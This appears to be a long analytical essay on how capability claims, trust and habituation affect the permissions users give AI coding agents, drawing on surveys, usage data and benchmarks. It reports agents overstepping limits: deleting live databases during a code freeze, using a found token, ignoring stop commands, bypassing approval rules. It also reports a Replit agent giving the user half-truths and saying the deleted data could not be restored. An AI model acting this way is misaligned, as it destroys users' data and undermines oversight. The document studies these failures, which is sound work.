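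Trust seems to affect how much people want to delegate. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, each of whom considered nine of 45 possible jobs for an agent. People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more of the job. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health care or professional work, and less willing to delegate activities they found fulfilling. In their written answers, they often wanted the agent to do most of the work while a person supervised it or made the final decision.

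This pattern suggests that belief in an agent's ability may lead people to give it more work without expanding its authority as much. A traveller may want an agent to find flights, compare prices and fill in forms, but still want to press "buy" themselves. However, the survey recorded preferences rather than behaviour, and the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study often supervised less than they said they would.

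### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to see a claim of expert-level ability and then measured the permissions they gave an agent. A brief search of the preprint server arXiv found no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere, so the main link in the hypothesis appears untested. Experiments like *Rating the Pitch* varied the description of a model but measured opinions and chat behaviour, while studies of delegation and permissions either did not vary the description or gave people accuracy figures.

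The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Participants would receive a cluttered project folder and earn a bonus for tidying it without losing certain valuable files. They would all use the same agent, with the same name and functions, and would differ only in what they had read about it.

| Description of the agent | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Name and functions only | What people do without a claim |
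| "PhD-level" | The effect of a general expert-level claim |
| "As good as a professional at organising files" | Whether a claim about the task has a greater effect |
| Its true rate of harmful actions in earlier trials | Whether exact information has a different effect from a slogan |

Before the agent started, participants would choose whether it had to ask before each action, which folders it could change and whether it could delete files permanently. These permissions would have no defaults, and participants' choices would be the main result. The researchers would also ask participants how capable they thought the agent was and how well they could do the job themselves. Half would answer before choosing permissions and half afterwards, because the questions alone might make people more careful.

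The agent would then follow a script, attempting the same actions for everyone, including a few that nobody had asked for. This part could follow *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which varied the permission system and recorded which overreaching actions people approved. In the group with a human in the loop, participants approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that appeared in permission prompts, or about 40%. The new experiment would keep the permission system the same and vary the capability claim. Because the agent would attempt the same harmful actions in every group, any difference in lost files would come from the permissions people granted and the prompts they approved.

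Half the participants in each group would work on a disposable copy of the folder, and the rest on the original, with no backup. If describing the agent as "PhD-level" led people to loosen permissions only on the disposable copy, the claim would do little harm. If it had the same effect on the original, people would be giving too much weight to the agent's supposed expertise and too little to the possible loss.

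A study could test whether belief in the agent's ability explains the effect by having some participants read the "PhD-level" claim and then watch the agent fail at a similar job before they choose its permissions. If they thought less of the agent but still gave it broad permissions, the claim would be influencing them in some other way, perhaps by making broad access seem normal. Having participants choose permissions again for a second job a week later would show whether the effect lasts.

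The experiment would need many participants because the effect is probably small. Suppose 40% of people choose auto-approve without a claim, and a claim raises belief in the agent by ten points out of 100. If permissions depend on belief as strongly as delegation did in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, about 45% would choose auto-approve after reading the claim. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability would require about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 for the four descriptions alone. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would require only about 390 per group. A study with 50 people per group, like many of those on capability claims, would probably not detect an effect even if the claim did change people's permissions.

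## How much authority do users give agents today?

Without an experiment on how capability claims affect the permissions users grant, the best evidence is how people use the agents they already have. The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzes millions of interactions with the company's models.

### What Claude Code users allow

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions behind them used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

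Anthropic explains both increases as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but users interrupt for many reasons other than preventing harm. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Users also interrupt only after the agent has begun to act, so they can stop a long rewrite that is going wrong but can't save the invoices if the agent deleted them with its first command.

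The 40% figure may understate how much authority experienced users grant. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many people who keep manual approval add blanket rules for convenience, such as one that lets the agent run any shell command. With that rule, an agent can delete or upload files without asking, even though its user never chose auto-approve.

Anthropic also collected these figures when manual approval was the default. Auto mode is now the default, so agents almost certainly act without a human check in a larger share of sessions, regardless of what users think of them.

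### Did model launches cause the growth?

Anthropic also tracked the longest turns. In late September 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 25 minutes. By early January 2026, one in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes, and the increase was smooth across model releases.

The longest agent turns have grown smoothly, which suggests that expert-level claims are not the main reason people let agents work for longer. Companies make most of these claims when they launch a model, so their effect should have appeared as a jump after each launch, then a plateau until the next. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to the models' abilities, which also change on launch day. Smooth growth fits better with causes that build up daily, such as users' experience, more ambitious projects and improvements to the software around the model.

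This argument has gaps. Turn length measures how long an agent works, which is only loosely related to what it is allowed to do. A claim can spread slowly, as people hear about a model from colleagues or switch to it weeks after the launch. The longest turns probably come from committed users, who need headlines least. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds throughout. The smooth growth is evidence against launch claims being the main influence on heavy users, but it is weak evidence about newcomers.

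If the older experiments with "expert" machines are a guide, claims about capability should influence newcomers most. Newcomers to Claude Code, who had used it fewer than 50 times, had limited evidence of how often it made mistakes, but they had already given up manual approval in a fifth of their sessions. Manual approval was the default, and one way to turn it off was an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions". Some of these users may have been working in isolated containers, or have learned to trust agents by using another company's. Others may have believed what they had read about the model. Anthropic's data can't separate these explanations because they don't include what users had read or believed.

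### How carefully people read permission prompts

Anthropic says that repeated clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, but if one prompt in 100 were harmful, a user who read them all carefully and refused only the harmful ones would accept 99%. A better measure of fatigue would be how often people accept harmful requests. That figure was about 40% in the experiment on user-written permission policies, but the participants were supervising a simulated agent, and nobody has published the equivalent for Claude Code.

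*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

People probably overstate their care in surveys like this. In Ma and colleagues' study, for example, professionals with little data-science experience supervised their agent less than they had said they would. The survey's sample is also small and unusual. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil.

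In the interviews, one practitioner was worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. But in the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

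Respondents also chose the conditions that make them more likely to grant a permission.

| Condition | Share more likely to grant permission |
|---|---|
| The agent can only read | 98.1% |
| It runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Its access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
| The user trusts the tool or vendor "based on experience or reputation" | 57.0% |
| Safeguards limit risky actions | 55.1% |

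The 57.0% figure is the most relevant to the hypothesis about expert-level claims, but it isn't enough to test it. A developer who has used an agent safely for a year would choose this answer, and so would one who has only read that its maker leads the industry. In the interviews, two practitioners said they grant more authority as they gain experience with an agent or model, and a third mentioned the vendor's reputation. A vendor's reputation can come from independent tests or a colleague's recommendation as well as from advertising. Separate questions about experience, recommendations and the company's own claims would have been more useful.

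More people say they respond to what an agent can access than to how much they trust it. But they may not notice the influence of advertising, and few would admit to a researcher that a slogan persuaded them.

### What developers say about trust

Surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, suggest that trust in AI fell while its use grew. *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) reports that 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it. The company's announcement of the same results, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), instead puts the share who trusted it at 29%, down from 40%.

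The two figures probably differ because the survey had two levels of trust. In 2025, 3.1% of respondents chose "highly trust" and 29.6% chose "somewhat trust", which together make 33%. The 29% figure seems to be "somewhat trust" alone, rounded down. The earlier 40% fits this explanation, because 40.3% chose "somewhat trust" in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024). With both levels counted, trust fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while distrust rose from 30% to 46%.

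The fall in trust from 2024 to 2025 is probably real, at least among the people who answer Stack Overflow's surveys. Its retrospective *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral answer, which would make the two years hard to compare. But the 2024 results already include one, "neither trust nor distrust", which 26.6% of respondents chose.

Meanwhile, many more developers began to use agents. In the 2025 survey, 14% used them daily at work. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports a figure of 37% from an April 2026 poll of 1,100 people. Most of them kept some control: 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval.

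Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked about trust in a new and more useful way, with answers that describe when people trust AI.

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

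Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI, compared with 31% the year before. The 87% counts every answer except "not for most work tasks" and "not sure". The comparison is misleading because the questions were different in the two years. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks could reasonably have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. The 6.6% who trust it with important decisions treat it most like an expert, and even they may have good reasons to.

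The surveys also reached different people. The trust question had 33,244 answers in 2025 and 14,304 in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear about the annual survey through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and email list. Developers who now ask an agent instead of visiting the site may never see the survey, while a poll about agents may attract people who already use them. The April poll had 1,100 respondents, so its sampling error is only about three percentage points, but a difference in who answered could explain part of the rise from 14% to 37%.

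Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives an even higher figure for daily use, 73%, but only among people who already use coding assistants or agents. The same post suggests that developers use AI less for work where mistakes are most serious. While 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well, only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems customers depend on.

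Some companies have also become more cautious about letting agents change production systems. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said their organisation let agents make some production changes without human review if automated checks passed, or was preparing to allow this within a year. In August, 56% said so. These figures combine current practice with plans, so companies may have dropped their plans without withdrawing any existing permission. A fall this large in one month may also mean that the two surveys reached different companies.

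### Why authority can grow while trust stays low

Developers can give an agent broad authority without trusting its output, because they can still reject the result. A programmer who expects mistakes may still let the agent edit code freely if tests will reveal most errors and the old version is easy to restore. Checking each edit beforehand would then take more time than it saves. The 48.0% who trust AI output when they can easily verify it may reason this way.

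Those who distrust AI may also not be the ones who delegate to it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 33% of respondents trusted AI output and 31% used agents at all, so every agent user could have been someone who trusted AI. By April 2026, 59% used agents, but the share who strongly agreed that agents' accuracy was a concern had also fallen, from 57% in the 2025 survey to 47%.

None of this explains why users give agents more authority as they gain experience. One possible cause is habituation, in which people pay less attention to permission prompts after seeing many of them. Claude Code users have plenty of time to get used to prompts, since Anthropic says they spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A third of the practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted to becoming less careful. But well-founded trust would also grow with use. Researchers could separate the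 two by comparing people who have used an agent for equal hours but seen different numbers of prompts, perhaps because some work in a sandbox. If habituation is the main cause, those who saw more prompts should turn them off sooner.

When manual approval was the default, some new users who wanted to give agents more autonomy presumably took time to find the setting, and Anthropic accepts that this may explain part of the rise. With auto mode as the default, the effect is probably reversed, because new users start by giving agents more autonomy and have to find the setting that reduces it.

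The evidence on employer pressure is mostly anecdotal. One practitioner with three hours to deliver work said, "I'm not going to read anything," and described testing the result and shipping it. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 50% of senior executives used agents daily, compared with 40% of full-stack developers. Enthusiastic executives may expect their staff to work faster, but the poll didn't cover whether anyone had loosened an agent's permissions because of pressure from a manager.

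Selection could explain much of the increase. Anthropic's figures cover everyone who signed up after 19 September 2025, but only people who kept using Claude Code can appear at the 750-session mark. To get there before the study came out in February, a person had to average about five sessions a day. Suppose that 20% of new users always chose auto-approve and the rest never did. The share would still double to 40% if the auto-approvers were about 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions. Real users do change their settings, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the published curve can't show how much of the increase it explains.

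The tools have also improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If outside users had similar results, part of the rise in auto-approve was a sensible response to a better product. But Anthropic's employees know the tool unusually well, and Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

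Experience, selection and better tools are probably the main causes of the rise in auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40%, because each fits the gradual pattern in Anthropic's data. Habituation fits it too, though the increase in interruptions suggests experienced users haven't stopped paying attention altogether. Expert-level claims are a less likely cause, because they would have to persuade people more at their 750th session than at their tenth. They could still help explain why new users chose auto-approve in 20% of sessions, or why people chose a particular agent.

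### The case that users delegate too little

Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. It argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". If so, the main problem is that users trust agents too little, and a bold claim about a model's ability might even bring their trust closer to what the model can do.

Users seem to give agents less autonomy than the models can handle. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet only about one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 42 minutes, and most lasted less than a minute. Anthropic's own staff intervened less as the year went on and had more success with their hardest tasks. Turn length also grew smoothly, which suggests that the models could already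 have worked for longer before people let them.

Anthropic's data on agents that customers built on its models are also fairly reassuring. The company had Claude classify nearly a million of these agents' tool calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible.

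Users who delegate too little spend time and attention approving harmless commands by hand. They can also lose money, as participants in Erlei and colleagues' experiment did by keeping decisions they could have handed to a more accurate system. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, and argues that people should be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters.

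The case against approving every action is stronger than the case for an overhang. METR's five hours is how long the task would take a person, while the 42 minutes is how long Claude worked. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of its work equals nearly five hours of a person's, and the gap disappears. Anthropic itself warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. METR's tests also had no real-world consequences, and the model had only an even chance of completing a five-hour task. Many turns may be short because the user asked for something small.

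An agent can take a long turn without having broad authority. It can work for an hour in a disposable container without putting anything valuable at risk, whereas an agent with access to a shared folder can delete that folder in two seconds. So a model may be ready for the longer job but not for access to the folder.

Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is about 8,000 actions, and if they were spread evenly, a job with 200 tool calls would include one or two. Claude judged each call without seeing the whole job, so it might have classed a deletion as reversible without knowing whether a backup existed. The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. People were involved in 67% of calls in complex work, compared with 87% in the simplest tasks, perhaps because approving every step becomes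 impractical on a long job.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells access to these agents. It benefits when customers give them longer jobs, and a legal requirement to approve every action would make its products slower to use. Still, it published the 93% figure and a long list of the study's limitations, neither of which helps it sell autonomy. The limits of the data are a larger problem. The data come from one company's models, nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. The study also doesn't report how often auto-approved actions caused damage, or whether an approval prompt would have prevented it, so nobody can tell from these data whether 40% is too high or too low.

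Users may well be giving agents too little authority over some actions and too much over others. A programmer in manual mode wastes time approving every harmless test run. If the programmer gets tired of this and switches to full auto-approve, the agent can make deletions as well as run tests without approval.

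## What do agent failures reveal about the authority users gave?

Anthropic's figures show how often people let Claude Code act unchecked, but not what damage it did. Accounts of real failures describe the damage, and some explain how the agent got the access it misused. To test the hypothesis about expert-level claims, they would also have to show what the user believed about the agent and whether that belief was why the agent had access. Four cases from July 2025 to July 2026, in which agents deleted things their users wanted to keep, show how rarely anyone records that information.

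### Replit: one database for testing and live data

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets users make software by describing what they want in ordinary language. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

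Lemkin had given the agent more access than he realised. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both test and live data, which SaaStr says its team never imagined. In a post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit promised Lemkin a refund and said it would separate test and live data by default.

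It is hard to say how capable Lemkin thought the agent was. Gizmodo quotes him calling it more addictive than any video game he had played, but also reports that by the fourth day the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs. According to Tom's Hardware, he still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day, although the agent had by then told him half-truths. He typed eleven warnings in capitals, so he didn't think the agent was reliable, but he presumably expected the warnings to work.

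After the deletion, he seems to have trusted the agent too much. It told him that the data could not be restored, and he apparently believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reverses changes to the database. The data was eventually recovered, but accounts differ on who recovered it. SaaStr writes of "our eventual successful data recovery", while a Fast Company article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Replit recovered it.

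Replit's website compared its product to "an entire team of software engineers on demand", Dhaka Stream reports. Replit also advertised it as "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. SaaStr later wrote that overselling AI leads to "dangerous overreliance and incidents like Lemkin's".

That remark is the most direct statement in the four cases that a capability claim contributed to the harm. But it comes near the end of a long post, among general lessons for the industry, and doesn't specify which claim Lemkin had believed or what he would otherwise have done. The same post describes the shared database as the biggest issue, and the database would have been shared even if the user had expected very little of the agent.

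### PocketOS: a token the agent found

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work on a test version of the system, the agent found a mismatch in the login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume contained the live database and its recent backups.

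The founder, Jeremy Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, described the nine-second deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion threw the business into chaos for 30 hours, and that Crane and Railway both say the data has since been restored.

Sources disagree about whether anyone gave the agent the access it used to delete PocketOS's database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS allowed it to work with access to the live production system. In The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, Crane says the agent used a token it had found. A token is a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and Crane says the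 company hadn't realised how much this one allowed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of public incident reports, says the token had been issued for managing web domains.

Both versions may be partly true. The agent could reach the token, so in practice it had access to the live system. But if Crane is right, nobody decided to let it delete anything there. Railway's reply fits this. Abdelwahab writes on the company's blog that nobody told the agent to delete a database, and that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated.

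The agent's own explanation of its failure is weak evidence. When Crane questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given" and had guessed instead of verifying. The Verge advises readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* says that agents sometimes write what will appease the user.

Crane's opinion of the model is clearer than that of any other user in these cases. Futurism reports that he expected vendors to say he should have used a better model, and answered, "We were running the best model the industry sells". He also blamed "two heavily-marketed vendors", so the model's reputation may have influenced his choice. It may also have made him less worried about running the agent where it could find live credentials, but he doesn't say so. He had given the agent explicit safety rules,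 which suggests that he didn't expect it to be faultless. He wrote all this after the loss, while arguing that the vendors were to blame.

Railway's design made the mistake worse. A deletion requested by a program was immediate and permanent, while a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions requested by programs.

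### An inbox and a website

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, watched an agent delete emails from her Gmail inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer. She told it several times to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

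This account comes from Wang and colleagues, who don't say what she had asked the agent to do or how much she trusted it. She presumably connected it to her inbox on purpose, though perhaps without meaning to let it delete anything. As an alignment researcher, she studies how AI systems fail to do what people want, so she probably wasn't naive about agents, but that doesn't explain why she gave this one access.

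The clearest grant of authority comes from a July 2026 case. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post. The developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent then ran a tool that empties a temporary database before using it, but gave the tool the live database instead. This erased the contents of all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews.

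The site was a personal project, and the developer restored part of the data from backups and other copies. Antipov blames both the agent's mistake and the decision to let it run dangerous commands on live data without confirmation. He doesn't say what the developer thought of the model or had read about it.

A similar story from September is too poorly documented to use. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the source is a Reddit post that is no longer online.

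### Did expert-level claims play a part?

None of the four cases fully supports the hypothesis, because none has evidence for every step from the claim to the loss.

| Case | Did the user knowingly give the access that caused the loss? | Sign that the user rated the agent highly | Bearing on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | Enthusiasm, but also eleven warnings | Weak support, from SaaStr's remark about overselling |
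| PocketOS | Probably not, though accounts conflict | "The best model the industry sells" | Reputation may have affected the choice of model, but probably not the access |
| Yue's inbox | Unclear | None in the account | Cannot tell |
| Website database | Yes | None in the account | Cannot tell |

Another incident that Wang and colleagues describe counts against the hypothesis as a general explanation. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, as it would have even if the engineer had a low opinion of it. Those permissions let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a change to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

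In the Replit, PocketOS and Kiro cases, the agent probably had access that nobody had knowingly decided to give it. If so, no user chose to grant that access because they believed the agent was highly capable. That belief could still have made users less likely to check for such access beforehand, but no account of these cases shows that it did.

More cases of the same kind wouldn't settle the question, because people rarely report an agent that worked as intended. If eight in ten people who lost data had considered their agent an expert, that would suggest a link only if the share were lower among people who lost nothing. Those involved also have reasons to shift blame, since a user who has lost a database can blame the advertising, and a seller can blame the user for giving too much access. Hardly anyone writes down why they granted access before something goes wrong.

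### What users complain about

Large collections of reports can't solve this problem either, but they show what kinds of failure people describe. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect or want, and left out failures of pure ability, such as a coding problem the agent couldn't solve. With a language model's help, they found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

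In 7.5% of the 6,623 reported failures, the agent expanded the scope of the task without permission. In another 4.2%, it did something consequential or hard to reverse without asking for confirmation when it should have. Unsanctioned scope expansion appeared in at most 0.3% of all the posts. These percentages don't measure how likely an agent is to overreach on a given task, because they are shares of failures or posts rather than tasks, and most successful tasks never lead to a post.

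Overreach makes up about 14% of the failures, counting cases where agents bypassed security controls, stepped outside their role or gave other agents too much power. Only 1.2% were complaints that an agent asked for permission it didn't need. Agents may ask for permission too little more often than too much, but people are probably also more likely to report a deleted folder than an unnecessary prompt.

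The shares may not even show which failures are most common. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and said whether the same thing had happened to them. How often users had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit, with a correlation of 0.03 between the two rankings. Only 14 to 17 people judged each type of failure, so the survey's ranking is rough too.

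The language model also missed about a third of the failures in a test against human readers. Most of the posts in that test were ones it had already flagged, so it probably missed a larger share of the failures in the full collection.

The survey suggests that a failure doesn't necessarily lead people to give agents less authority. Participants who had experienced a failure rated their willingness to delegate again 0.87 points higher on a five-point scale than those who thought it could happen but hadn't experienced it. They may have learned to cope with such failures. But the participants were recruited as frequent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a disaster was unlikely to be included.

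People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one were more likely to suggest changing its instructions or checking its work by hand. Lemkin's eleven warnings show the weakness of relying on instructions, since an agent can still do what it was told not to do if it has the access.

### What incident databases record

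Wang and colleagues took their 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 types, which can overlap. In 261 incidents, or 38%, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In 44, or 6%, permission given for one purpose carried over to another, as when Kiro inherited the engineer's access.

Many of these systems are not AI agents in the usual sense. One, an image editor, lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. Wang and colleagues therefore separated the 242 incidents in which the system took the lead from the 453 in which a person was involved at each step. Systems went beyond what users had delegated in 38% of incidents in each group. Permissions carried over in 12% of the incidents where the system took the lead and 4% of the others.

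The two groups differed most in whether anyone could step in. In 22% of the incidents where the system took the lead, people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, compared with 1% of the others. In the PocketOS case, for example, Crane had nine seconds to step in.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover publicly documented incidents and can't show how often failures happen in use. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and those where the system took the lead are mostly recent, so some of the differences may come from changes in technology or reporting. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had not selected, they found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or one for every three included.

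The type closest to misplaced trust is unhealthy dependence, in which people rely on a system for support, judgment or tasks they used to manage themselves. It accounts for only five of the 242 incidents where the system took the lead. One involved a Tesla driver who had posted videos praising Autopilot. On his final trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. Wang and colleagues attribute his reliance to months of the system working as expected, not to its name or advertising.

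Five is probably an undercount, because a reporter can establish that a database was deleted much more easily than they can establish what its owner believed. The incident databases don't record how much a system could do on its own, whether a person had to approve its actions, or whether the damage was reversible. To test the effect of expert-level claims, they would also need to record what users had heard about the agent and why they gave it access.

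### How often do agents overstep under pressure?

A benchmark can count successes as well as failures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether agents stay within what a user has authorised. They turned each of 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into a task with simulated files and services, and created 242 variations. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account has overstepped, even if it finds the right fix.

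Four models each attempted all 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent overstepped in 19.2% of them. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user can expect an agent to overstep in one of every five delegated tasks, but this would hold only for tasks like those in their benchmark, which they designed to lead agents to overstep. Every task puts some pressure on the agent, for example through a message from someone else, a stored memory or a file it finds. Every task also leaves the forbidden action technically possible, to test whether the agent will hold back by itself. An agent that tidies an ordinary folder will usually face less pressure, and its permissions may block some of the actions it shouldn't take.

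The 19.2% figure could also be too low for these tasks, because the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance. But newer models may do better, since GPT-6 Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test of unintended outcomes.

The benchmark offers little reason to treat skill as evidence of restraint. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the overall rate. GLM 5.3 completed about 95% of its tasks but had the highest rates of finishing a task while overstepping. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program, completion and overstepping were uncorrelated. This test is limited because three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, which leaves little difference in skill to compare. Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort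 (19.3%).

In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted an instruction to mislead them (17.6%). A user who gives an agent broad access therefore still runs a risk, even if the agent can only access files from trusted sources.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, or the agents may have asked more often on tasks where they were already less likely to overstep. The simulated user refused every forbidden action an agent proposed, but real people are less strict, as the experiment on user-written permission policies showed.

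### When the work is good but the action is unwanted

An agent can make an error, do something the user didn't want, or both. The developer whose website lost its data had allowed the agent to work on the live database, where it made a technical error. The Replit agent changed a system it had been told to leave alone, so even flawless changes would have been unwanted. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but it might still take actions its user wanted to keep for themselves.

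*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) examined unwanted agent actions in a study of 20 computer science students. Each student used OpenClaw, with invented documents and a test email account, to find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check which file to submit for an assignment. After each of the five jobs, students rated the agent on several 1-to-5 scales.

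| Job | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students objected. Yet most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without the user's approval rather than that it made a mistake.

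The students had been told to use the agent to send the email, so sending it wasn't overreach in the ordinary sense. One student admitted asking the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the email. People may therefore explicitly give an agent authority and realize only afterwards that they wanted to keep the final decision. This can happen even if they judge the agent's ability correctly.

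The submission check suggests that high stakes alone don't make people want control. Choosing the wrong file could have hurt a student's grade, but the agent only recommended one, and the student could check it before submitting. By contrast, an email can't be unsent, and someone else reads it.

The email's quality may explain more of the students' regret than Pochampally and colleagues allow, because the students also rated the agent least successful on that job. A version that showed a draft first would have been a useful comparison. All the students also did the jobs in the same order, and the sample was small and technically skilled.

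Of the 20 students, 14 considered OpenClaw more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 considered it riskier, so at least 12 thought it was both. They also strongly agreed (4.60 out of 5) that they preferred to approve important actions. People can evidently think highly of an agent's ability and still not want it to act freely. But these students had just watched the agent send an email without showing it to them first, and nobody had told them beforehand that it was an expert.

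## Can better information and honest advertising correct misplaced trust?

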